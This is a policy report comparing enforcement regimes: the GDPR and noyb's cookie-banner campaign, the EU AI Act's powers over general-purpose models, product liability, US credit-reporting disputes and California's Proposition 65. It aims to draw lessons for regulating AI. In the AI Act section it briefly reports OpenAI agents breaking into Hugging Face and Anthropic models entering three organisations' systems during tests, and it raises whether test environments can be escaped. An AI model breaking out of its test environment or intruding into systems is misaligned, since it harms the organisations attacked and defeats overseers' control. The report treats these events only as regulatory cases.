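People harmed by a violation can claim compensation in court, but they have rarely done so. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a claimant must prove some damage, though it need not be serious. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court accepted loss of control over one's data as damage. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for a Facebook user whose details had leaked, a sum few people would hire a lawyer to recover. Under Illinois's biometric law, a plaintiff can claim ten times as much without proving any harm.

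### Did websites change?

The GDPR had an immediate effect on tracking, but much of it did not last. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, although some effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Perhaps website owners had prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when it didn't come, but the study cannot confirm that.

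Other changes lasted longer. Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones, and found that the Europeans stored 26 percent less data two years after the GDPR took effect. This is probably the best evidence that the law reduced risk, since a firm that stores less data has less to steal, although the study didn't count thefts. Aridor, Che and Salz compared travel websites inside and outside the EU, and found that the company that tracked visitors for these sites could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers after the law, apparently because some people used the new ways to opt out.

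Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent banners on 680 popular British websites in January 2020, when EU law still applied there. Only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements that the researchers derived from the law. In an experiment with 40 people, they also found that removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A website that includes the button can therefore expect to have fewer visitors whose data it can use for targeted ads. For example, if 90 of 100 visitors accept without the button and 67 accept with it, the site loses about a quarter of those visitors.

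These studies measure the effect of the law more than the effect of enforcing it. France offers a better test of enforcement. At the end of 2021, its regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. It also threatened to fine each company €100,000 a day if the problem was not fixed within three months. Google began adding a "reject all" button across Europe in April 2022, soon enough after the order that the order very likely caused the change. The regulator reported that the share of popular French websites setting more than six third-party cookies fell from 24 to 12 percent between January 2021 and August 2022, though it was assessing its own campaign and cookies are only one way to track people. France could act quickly because it used an older cookie law that did not require it to wait for Ireland's regulator.

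An order can also change what an AI developer does. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a button with which users confirmed their age. The form gave people a real choice, but the button did not verify age, so a child could click it.

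### noyb's month to fix a cookie banner

In May 2021 noyb, a private group, began a campaign against unlawful cookie banners that combined a cure period with a threat to complain. Its software scanned popular websites, and its lawyers reviewed the results. The software looked for more than 15 types of violation, and noyb planned to scan up to 10,000 sites, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Each company received a draft complaint, instructions for changing its banner, and one month to make the changes. If it did not comply fully, noyb would file the complaint with a data protection authority.

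The first batch covered 516 websites. According to noyb (2021), their owners corrected 42 percent of the violations within 30 days, but 82 percent of the companies still had at least one left, so it filed 422 complaints with ten authorities. Companies evidently made the fixes that burdened them least. Only 18 percent had added a "reject" button or something similar, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2021).

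In March 2022 noyb sent draft complaints to another 270 website operators, according to IAPP's *NGO serves latest round of cookie complaints* (2022). This time the operators had 60 days to comply, according to noyb's *More Cookie Banners to go*. The extra time didn't raise compliance. In a later round with a 60-day limit, companies corrected 24 percent of the violations, and noyb filed 226 complaints with 18 authorities. Its chairman, Max Schrems, said the campaign had reached the "hopeless cases", which is plausible because the companies most willing to comply may already have done so.

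California's attorney general reported a much better result, with 75 percent of notified businesses complying within 30 days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because noyb required companies to fix everything and California's opt-out link costs a website less than a prominent "reject" button. But the attorney general could also sue for penalties, while noyb could only ask the authorities to act. A company that knew how slowly they worked had little reason to worry about a draft complaint.

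The legal position was also uncertain at first. The authorities set up a joint task force to deal with the complaints, but it did not report until January 2023, nearly two years after the first letters. Most authorities agreed that a banner without a "reject" option on the first page was unlawful, so the campaign helped to clarify the rules for every website.

The small organisation noyb did the checking and most of the drafting that the authorities would otherwise have done, and a single piece of software let a few lawyers review hundreds of companies. The method works because anyone can see a cookie banner. A similar group could scan for missing AI labels or missing summaries of training data, but it could not scan a developer's internal safety tests.

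### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required all providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes the data without giving anyone access to it, a limit of disclosure rules that Shen and colleagues also point out. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, protect them from theft, report serious incidents and reduce "systemic" risks, such as loss of control over a model or its use in cyberattacks.

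A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that the code and similar standards leave providers a lot of discretion, which could weaken the limits on agents. Developers write much of what the enforcer later checks, as they do with California's safety frameworks.

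For the first year nobody could enforce these duties, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission had to rely on dialogue with developers and their willingness to cooperate. The limits of this approach became clear when Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model, but officials were still asking for Mythos, according to IAPP. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission could not compel developers to provide access until August.

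Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to hand over information, give access to a model or reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also make the provider withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so a company with €20 billion in turnover risks €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a provider can also be fined just for refusing an information request. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft procedural rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a developer could not easily avoid a fine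 by delaying.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package delayed the rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

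The package also shifted work from national authorities to Brussels. The AI Office already had sole authority over general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It now also enforces the transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems that a company builds on its own model and for AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This avoids the GDPR's dependence on Ireland's regulator. But if a small company builds an agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the agent while the AI Office supervises the model. When the agent causes harm, the two regulators may first have to work out whether the agent or the model was at fault.

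### Does the AI Office have enough technical staff?

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies at the end of July. The office can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts, who held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents in October, according to the European Commission.

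None of the US state offices described so far is known to have a comparable team, and Colorado budgeted for 0.4 of an employee. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even if all 38 newcomers joined the safety unit, it would have only about half that number. Its staff also have to check companies that know their own models much better than outsiders do. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and other groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

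### The first requests under the new powers

The Commission used its powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Accounts differ on what each company had to answer. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report, instead describes copyright questions sent to more than 30 companies and a separate safety request sent to selected developers. The safety request covered how these developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside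 evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' advice.

The first real test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, an official said, according to Euronews. California, by contrast, had no right to a report about the Hugging Face hack. Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

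In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Both incidents happened during tests, so a formal case would have to deal with the act's exemption for research, which some lawyers think covers them. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. That argument should be easier to make if the model under test was already on sale in Europe. If it fails, neither the act nor California's law would cover the most serious known failures of control, and the act's maximum fine of 3 percent would matter no more than California's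 $1 million did.

So far, the act has produced useful information and access, but nobody outside the companies has shown that their test environments are harder to escape from than they were in July.

### How private parties can act

The AI Act gives individuals no right to damages, but private parties in Europe can still start proceedings over AI in several ways.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can get |
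| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint to the AI Office | Anyone, about AI systems it supervises; businesses that build on a model, about the model's provider | An investigation, if the office chooses to open one |
| GDPR claim | People harmed by misuse of their data | Compensation |
| Collective action | Approved consumer organisations and public bodies | An injunction, and compensation where the law provides for it |
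| Product liability claim | People injured by a defective product | Compensation |

The complaint channel for businesses could be valuable because a company that builds medical software on someone else's model may notice errors in the provider's documentation long before an official does. The company can complain about breaches of the provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but it may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. Employees of AI companies can use a separate, confidential whistleblower tool.

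A 2020 directive lets approved organisations bring collective actions against businesses that break certain EU laws and harm consumers' collective interests. Article 110 of the AI Act added the act to those laws. An organisation can seek an injunction without showing that any particular consumer lost money, whereas the advocacy groups in California must each show their own loss. Compensation is harder to get, since the directive doesn't create a new right to it, and a group that loses generally pays the other side's costs. Collective actions also protect only consumers, so a business whose servers an AI agent has attacked would have to sue on another basis.

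noyb is an approved organisation in Austria and Ireland. Its dispute with Meta over AI training shows how complaints and suits can work together. In June 2024 noyb complained in 11 countries about Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. Meta paused the plan within days at the Irish authority's request, and later improved its notices and objection form. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training before it began. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta started four days later. The complaints delayed the training by almost a year and made it easier for people to object, but Meta still trained on the posts of everyone who did not object.

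### The new product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Like the old one, it does not require an injured person to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and caused the harm. Proving a defect in an AI product is difficult because the company usually holds the evidence. American plaintiffs can get it through discovery, but most European courts have offered nothing as broad.

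Suppose an app uses AI to recommend insulin doses, and a patient collapses after following its advice. The patient has the app's message and the hospital record, but not the company's test results for the app or other users' complaints. Under the directive, a patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, since raw computer logs, for example, could run to 200,000 pages.

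If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes this if the patient shows that the app failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the AI Office finds that a developer broke the AI Act, that finding could therefore help a later plaintiff, provided the rule was a safety requirement of this kind.

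Disclosure may still not be enough, because even the developer may be unable to explain why a neural network recommended a particular dose. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect, the causal link or both, a court must presume them when the patient shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In effect, the party that knows more about the system has to explain more, and a developer with good test records has a better defence than one that never ran the tests. Unlike a duty to publish a policy, this gives developers a financial reason to do real testing.

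The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of private data files. It therefore suits cases like those against OpenAI and Character.AI better than claims of discrimination or breach of privacy. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it, because only individuals can, and the directive excludes property and data used solely for business. The EU considered a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025. Companies attacked by an AI agent therefore have to rely on each country's ordinary liability law.

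## Credit reporting in the United States

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Americans have long been able to make a lender investigate an entry it reported on their credit records, and to sue if it investigates badly. They can't sue the lender for reporting a wrong entry in the first place, because the Act leaves enforcement of that duty to public authorities. The Act therefore combines public-only enforcement, a private right of action and something close to a cure period, since a lender can correct a disputed entry before the consumer can sue. The private right is narrower than the one Europeans will have from next week, when a patient harmed by an AI app will be able to ask a court for the developer's records.

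### Two duties for the same lender

Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect data about people's debts, mostly from lenders and debt collectors. The bureaus sell reports to companies deciding whether to offer someone a loan, a job or a flat.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681s–2*, a lender may not report information that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate. But if the lender clearly gives consumers an address for complaints, its main duty is only to stop reporting a wrong entry once the consumer has written to that address.

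When a consumer disputes an entry with a credit bureau and the bureau passes the dispute on, the lender must investigate and report back, normally within 30 days. If the lender can't verify the entry, it must correct, delete or block it. A consumer who complains directly to the lender may also be entitled to an investigation, but can't sue if the lender does it badly.

| | Reporting accurate data | Investigating a dispute |
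| --- | --- | --- |
| When the duty begins | When the lender sends data to a bureau | When a bureau passes on the dispute |
| Who can enforce it | Federal and state authorities | The consumer and the same authorities |
| What the consumer can win in a private suit | Nothing | Proven losses, or $100 to $1,000 if the violation was wilful |

The U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* lets a court add punitive damages for wilful violations. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that "wilful" includes reckless violations. If the lender was merely negligent, consumers can recover only losses they can prove, plus legal fees. Consumers can also sue the bureaus, which must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy".

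### Why a dispute works like a cure period

Suppose a bank reports 10,000 wrong entries a year and could prevent them with checks that cost $200,000. If 5 percent of the affected customers dispute the error, and each investigation costs $20, the bank spends $10,000 on disputes. Under the act, it owes those customers nothing if it corrects the entries on time, and it owes nothing to the 9,500 who don't dispute. A bank that cares only about cost will wait for disputes, just as a developer with a guaranteed cure waits for a notice.

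The consumer sends the notice, so this system depends less on an attorney general's budget. But consumers see only their own files, so if faulty software caused 10,000 errors, one person's dispute may fix only one. And a customer who has already lost a mortgage doesn't get it back when the bank corrects the record.

Public authorities could deal with the faulty software, but they bring few cases. Mithal, an associate director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the agency had brought just over 30 cases under the act in a decade, against bureaus, lenders and users of reports combined. In one, the debt buyer Asset Acceptance paid $2.5 million over several alleged violations, including reporting data it had reason to believe was wrong. States can seek damages over a lender's inaccurate data only if the lender has disobeyed a court order to stop.

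Officials can at least use disputes to decide where to look. In December 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares enforcement with the FTC, told the major credit bureaus to identify the data suppliers that drew the most disputes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015).

### How many people have errors in their reports

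Congress ordered the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports. For its 2012 study, the FTC chose 1,001 people to match the general public in demographics and credit scores. They went through 2,968 of their own credit reports with a trained helper, disputed anything that looked seriously wrong, and then received new reports.

Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26 percent) disputed something and 206 (21 percent) got at least one report changed. The changes altered the credit scores of 129 people (13 percent). Errors had put 5 percent of participants in a worse risk category, which probably made borrowing more expensive. Five percent of the roughly 200 million Americans in the bureaus' files would be about 10 million people.

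The study counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report, but a bureau can also change a report because a lender doesn't reply. On the other hand, participants had little reason to dispute mistakes that helped them, and most consumers either check their reports without a trained helper or don't check them.

The FTC's 2015 follow-up covered 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was right, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to drop their disputes. Their belief doesn't prove that the reports were wrong, but when a system relies on consumers to find errors, errors can remain if consumers give up. The FTC also found that deleted information had reappeared for only two people, about 1 percent of those whose reports had been changed.

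The CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, nearly six times as many as in 2020. Credit or consumer reporting accounted for 85 percent of the 2024 complaints. Reporting errors can't have increased that fast. Companies that charge people to "repair" their credit send complaints in bulk, and some of those complaints challenge accurate debts, so the total is a poor measure of how many reports are wrong.

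### How a letter becomes a code

In 2012 the CFPB found that the credit bureaus resolved about 15 percent of disputed items themselves and passed the rest to lenders, mostly through a shared computer system called e-OSCAR. A clerk at the bureau reads the consumer's letter and picks a short code, such as the one for "not his or hers", sometimes adding a line of text. The lender compares the disputed entry with its own records and answers with another code.

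Suppose a bank confuses two customers named Maria Lopez and puts one woman's unpaid card debt on the other's record. The other woman sends the credit bureau a letter with proof that she never lived at the address on the account. The bureau passes the dispute to the bank as a code, and the bank checks whether the bureau's entry matches its own database. It does, because the mistake came from that database, so the bank reports the debt as verified. The bank and the bureau have both met the deadline and recorded each step, but the error is still there. They have met their duty to investigate only on paper, which costs little. The bureau also has little commercial reason to do more, since its main customers are lenders.

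For years the bureaus generally didn't forward consumers' documents. In 2013 they added a way to attach the documents, but the problem persisted. In January 2025 Equifax agreed to pay $15 million after the CFPB found that it had ignored consumers' evidence and let deleted errors return to reports. Equifax was receiving about 765,000 disputes a month. The CFPB also sued Experian that January over what it called sham investigations.

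### What counts as a reasonable investigation

Several courts have refused to accept data matching alone as an investigation. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled for Jennifer Cushman, a student who said someone had opened credit cards in her name. TransUnion had only asked the card companies whether its data matched theirs. Its clerks earned $7.50 an hour and were expected to complete ten investigations an hour. The court held that a bureau may have to look beyond the original source of the information, depending on how reliable the source is and what checking would cost.

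Linda Johnson won a similar case against a lender, MBNA, in 2004. The bank insisted that she shared responsibility for her husband's card debt, although she said she was only an authorized user. Its staff had checked their database but not looked for the original application. A jury awarded her $90,300, and an appeals court upheld the award. In 2016 another appeals court applied similar reasoning to debt buyers, whose records are often little more than a spreadsheet of names and balances.

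A 2009 ruling held that a lender's investigation only has to be reasonable in light of what the credit bureau told it, so a vague code from the bureau can justify a shallow check. The consumer can then sue the bureau for failing to pass on the relevant information, but must prove a different violation.

These cases need little technical capacity. A lawyer can ask an employee under oath which records they opened and how long they spent, and a jury can judge the answer. Checking whether a developer properly investigated a dangerous behaviour in its model would be much harder.

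### Did the suits make reports more accurate?

Nobody can isolate the effect of enforcement design here, because Congress created both the accuracy and investigation duties in 1996 and they apply to the same lenders nationwide, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The FTC has not repeated its study of credit report errors. When Consumer Reports asked volunteers to check their reports in 2021, 34 percent of nearly 6,000 found an error, but people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer.

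In 2008 the three bureaus settled a class action over debts that bankruptcy courts had cancelled but that still appeared as unpaid. They agreed to assume that most debts from before a bankruptcy had been cancelled unless they had evidence otherwise, which corrected records for people who had never filed a dispute.

Public enforcement produced a larger change. In 2015 settlements with New York and 31 other states, the bureaus agreed to have trained staff review consumers' documents and to tighten their rules for debts in collection. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York later estimated that the new standards had removed every collection account from the reports of about 8 million people. Some of those debts were probably real, so the figure doesn't measure how much accuracy improved, but individual disputes could not have had that effect.

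A company may also change little after losing a private suit. TransUnion sold an alert that warned businesses if a customer's name resembled one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. It wrongly flagged Sandra Cortez, who sued and won $150,000 after a judge reduced the jury's award. An appeals court upheld the result in August 2010. Six months later, TransUnion was still matching people by first and last name alone.

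### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. A jury awarded about $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million, according to Wilson Sonsini's *No Harm, No Foul* (2021).

In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that most of the 8,185 class members had no standing in federal court. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses during the seven months at issue, including Ramirez, had standing. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files but did not have standing, because no business had received it in that time. Troutman Pepper's *Supreme Court Decision* (2021) summarises the rule that a risk of harm that never materialises is not a concrete injury.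 The Court compared an unsent report to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

TransUnion had been equally careless with all 8,185 names, but at the same award per person, the ruling reduced what it could owe from about $40 million to about $9 million. Its liability now depended on which of those people happened to apply for credit during those months, which weakens a company's incentive to match names carefully.

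Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision* notes that what TransUnion did with the reports mattered, and that a mere failure to follow internal procedures didn't count. Under that reasoning, if Congress let users claim $1,000 each from a developer that released a model without a required safety test, and the model hurt nobody, a federal court would probably dismiss their claims, however reckless the release was. Victims could sue once the model caused a disaster, but by then the developer might be unable to pay them.

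People at risk can still ask a federal court for an injunction if the danger is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", as Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* points out. Someone facing a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe would have trouble meeting that test. The Court also reasoned that letting unharmed people sue would intrude on the executive's power to enforce the law. Its approach leaves public authorities to do most of the enforcement against risks that have not yet caused harm.

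### The route through state courts

Federal limits on standing do not bind state courts, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows suits there. Many plaintiffs have sued in state court, according to LexBlog. If a defendant moves such a case to federal court, the judge may send it back because the plaintiff lacks federal standing.

Illinois has now largely closed this route for unharmed consumers. Calley Fausett sued the pharmacy chain Walgreens because its receipts showed ten digits of her prepaid card number, when federal law allows five. Her class had about 1.6 million members, so at $100 to $1,000 each, Walgreens faced damages of $160 million to $1.6 billion. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Fausett v. Walgreen Co* (2025) that she lacked standing. Vedder Price's *Illinois Supreme Court Places Standing Limits on Plaintiffs’ Ability to Assert Statutory* explains that she had to show a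 real injury because the act doesn't expressly state who can sue for damages. Illinois's biometric law does state who can sue, so people there can still bring claims over a missing consent form.

Lawsuits over receipts are a good argument for limits. The rule that Fausett relied on also bans printing a card's expiry date. Soon after businesses had to comply, consumers filed hundreds of suits over receipts that properly hid the card number but showed the expiry date. Congress found in 2008 that none of the suits alleged harm to anyone's identity, and it retroactively protected the merchants from claims of wilful violation.

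California's appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff needs a concrete injury to sue. In June 2026, in *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc*, the California Court of Appeal let a truck driver pursue a claim over defective background-check forms without one, reasoning that Congress had allowed damages for the violation itself. Another California appeals court had ruled the opposite way in 2022, and Fliegel and Simons (2026) write in *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement* that the new decision deepens the split. The decision doesn't help plaintiffs who rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a loss of money or property. A state legislature that wants people to sue over AI risks before anyone is hurt should therefore write into the law who can sue and that they need no injury beyond the violation.

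### Fewer federal enforcers

While the Supreme Court was leaving more enforcement to public authorities, the CFPB, the main federal enforcer, began to withdraw. In February 2025 its new leadership ordered staff to stop most of their work, and the agency soon dropped a case accusing TransUnion of deceptive marketing. Congress cut the agency's maximum funding by almost half that July.

An internal memo from April 2025 set out a plan to halve the number of examinations but listed inaccurate data from lenders among the remaining priorities. But such cases depend on examiners who can look inside a bank's systems, and the agency's leadership was trying to dismiss most of the staff. State attorneys general can still sue, as they did effectively before the 2015 settlements, although the extra hurdle for damages remains. Consumers can still challenge bad investigations, but under the act only officials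 can bring accuracy cases against lenders.

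## California's Proposition 65 on toxic chemicals

Proposition 65, which California's voters approved in 1986, lets anyone sue a business that exposes people to a listed toxic chemical without warning them, even if nobody has become ill. The business then has to prove that the exposure was too small to need a warning. Manufacturers have often removed a chemical rather than print a warning about it, while other businesses have put up signs. Levels of several listed chemicals in Americans' bodies have fallen, although it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Lawyers' fees made up about three-quarters of the settlement money in 2017 and 2018.

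### A bounty for private plaintiffs

The ballot measure declared that state agencies had failed to give Californians "adequate protection" (Polsky and Schwarzman, *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, 2020), so it did not leave enforcement to those agencies alone. The state lists more than 850 chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Starting one year after a chemical is listed, a business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before exposing anyone to it.

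A private plaintiff must send a notice to the business, the attorney general and local prosecutors, and then wait 60 days. If no prosecutor is pursuing the violation by then, the plaintiff can sue. The wait gives prosecutors time to take over the case. A business that adds a warning during the 60 days can still owe a penalty for the time before. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per day for each violation. The plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty as a bounty, the state gets the rest, and the business usually also pays the plaintiff's lawyers. Federal pollution laws also let citizens sue, but without a bounty.

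Private plaintiffs don't have to show that they lost money or were injured. By 2017 the law had produced more than 22,000 notices and 5,000 suits, and public prosecutors had brought only a few hundred of those suits. Private enforcers sent over 2,600 notices from the start of 2026 to about July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026). New York City's hiring law, by comparison, drew two complaints in two years. The difference is partly due to money and partly because anyone can buy a product and send it to a laboratory, whereas a job applicant can't test an employer's software.

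### Who has to prove what

In most lawsuits, the plaintiff has to prove every part of the case. Under Proposition 65, the plaintiff has to show that the business knowingly exposed people to a listed chemical without a warning. The business then has to show that the exposure was below the level that requires a warning. For a chemical that causes cancer, that level is the exposure that would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. For a chemical that causes reproductive harm, it is one-thousandth of the dose at which scientists observe no effect.

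California has set an exposure level of 0.5 micrograms a day for lead's reproductive effects. If a laboratory finds 0.1 micrograms of lead per gram in a frozen shellfish product, a 100-gram serving contains 10 micrograms, 20 times the daily level, and the plaintiff has enough to start a case. The seller can answer that its customers eat the product only once a month, which averages 0.33 micrograms a day, below the state's level. But the seller has to prove both how often people eat it and that averaging over a month makes sense for a substance that can harm a fetus. Makers of baby food and juice won a case partly with this kind of averaging, which an appeals court upheld in 2015, but they needed a trial and expert witnesses.

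The rule saves the state much technical work. A regulator that wants to ban or limit a chemical usually has to study how people use it, estimate the risk and defend the estimate in court, while manufacturers benefit from delay. Under Proposition 65, a business without a clear threshold has to develop and defend its own, so it has a reason to want the state to set one. The state has set more than 300 thresholds. Where it has not, experts argue over the number in court or the parties agree on one in a settlement. The state also takes most of its list of chemicals from other scientific bodies, although its own experts have added dozens that nobody else had listed.

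CalChamber, a business lobby that has sued the state over the law, complains in *Proposition 65* (2025) that this makes a defendant "guilty until proven innocent". That is an exaggeration, because the plaintiff still has to prove the exposure. But the complaint is partly fair for small firms, which may find it cheaper to settle than to pay for a study showing that they did nothing wrong.

An AI law could divide the burden of proof in the same way. A plaintiff might show that a chatbot gives minors instructions for self-harm, and the developer, which has the usage data, would then have to show that the chatbot does so less often than a set rate. This would work for behaviour that outsiders can test with a few hundred prompts, but it would work badly for catastrophic risks, because outsiders often can't run the relevant tests and nobody has agreed on an equivalent of 0.5 micrograms a day.

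### Lead and cadmium in frozen seafood

Private testing can support a public prosecution, as it did in a recent case against the Pacific American Fish Company. Private enforcers tested the company's products and found lead and cadmium above the state's levels, according to CFSI (2026), a seafood trade group. The attorney general then brought claims under Proposition 65 and the Unfair Competition Law, the statute he later used against OpenAI. In January 2026 a court approved a settlement that requires the company to change its processing to reduce contamination, give the required warnings, and pay $248,000 in penalties and legal fees.

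The attorney general settled with two smaller seafood companies in April 2025. One of them, Jayone, agreed to pay $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees to settle claims about nine products, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026). Jayone's duties were also lighter, partly because it sells seafood rather than processing it.

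The state needed little technical capacity of its own to discover this problem. Checking whether the new processing works is also fairly simple, since anyone can retest the seafood. But the settlement allows warnings as well as cleaner processing, so some of the metal may stay in food that carries a label.

### What blood and urine samples show

The best evidence on risk reduction comes from *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024). The study covers 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016, using a federal health survey that takes blood and urine samples from about 5,000 people a year. California listed 11 of the chemicals during that period, so the researchers could compare levels before and after listing.

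To isolate the law's effect, they compared the change in California with the change elsewhere:

effect = (California after − California before) − (other states after − other states before)

If levels fell by 30 percent in California and 10 percent elsewhere, for example, the extra fall would suggest that the listing had worked. The researchers also adjusted for differences in age, sex, income and ethnicity.

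Levels of six of the eleven chemicals fell after listing, including toluene, chloroform and bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and can linings. But none of the eleven changed significantly more or less in California than elsewhere. After listing, BPA levels fell by roughly a third in California and by 40 percent in other states, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The law may have had no effect, and levels may have fallen everywhere for other reasons. Or the law may have lowered levels across the country. Manufacturers told researchers that when they reformulate a product for California, they usually change it nationwide. In that case people in Texas also benefit, and comparing them with Californians hides the effect. Privacy researchers had the same difficulty with companies that use one website for every state.

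Some evidence favours the first explanation. Levels also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that were not listed during the study, including parabens, preservatives that consumer campaigns had targeted. Californians had lower levels of 18 of the 37 chemicals than other Americans did, but this was about as common for unlisted chemicals as for listed ones. For chemicals linked to diesel exhaust, the most likely cause is separate California rules that cut diesel emissions by 78 percent between 1990 and 2014.

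The pattern of substitution is better evidence that the law changed what manufacturers did. Median BPA levels fell by 15 percent between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, just after California first listed it. Over the same period, levels of bisphenol S (BPS), a close relative that was not listed, rose by 20 percent. Levels of the plastic softener DEHP fell after its listing in 2003, while levels of DiNP, a substitute softener, rose. California listed DiNP in 2013, and its median level then fell by 65 percent between the last two surveys. General public concern about chemicals would not obviously produce this sequence, although other laws and campaigns targeted the same group of softeners.

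Substitution also means that a fall in one chemical overstates the reduction in risk. Knox and colleagues consider some of the replacements similarly harmful, and suggest requiring businesses to switch to safer alternatives. California eventually listed BPS, and penalties began to apply at the end of 2024. BPS accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025, according to the National Law Review. CEH's *Consent Judgment*, a private settlement negotiated by an environmental group, has already created a working standard, under which a product with more than 200 parts per million of BPS does not count as BPS-free unless the company can show otherwise. An AI law that lists specific prohibited features would have the same weakness if developers could replace a listed feature with an unlisted one that does similar harm.

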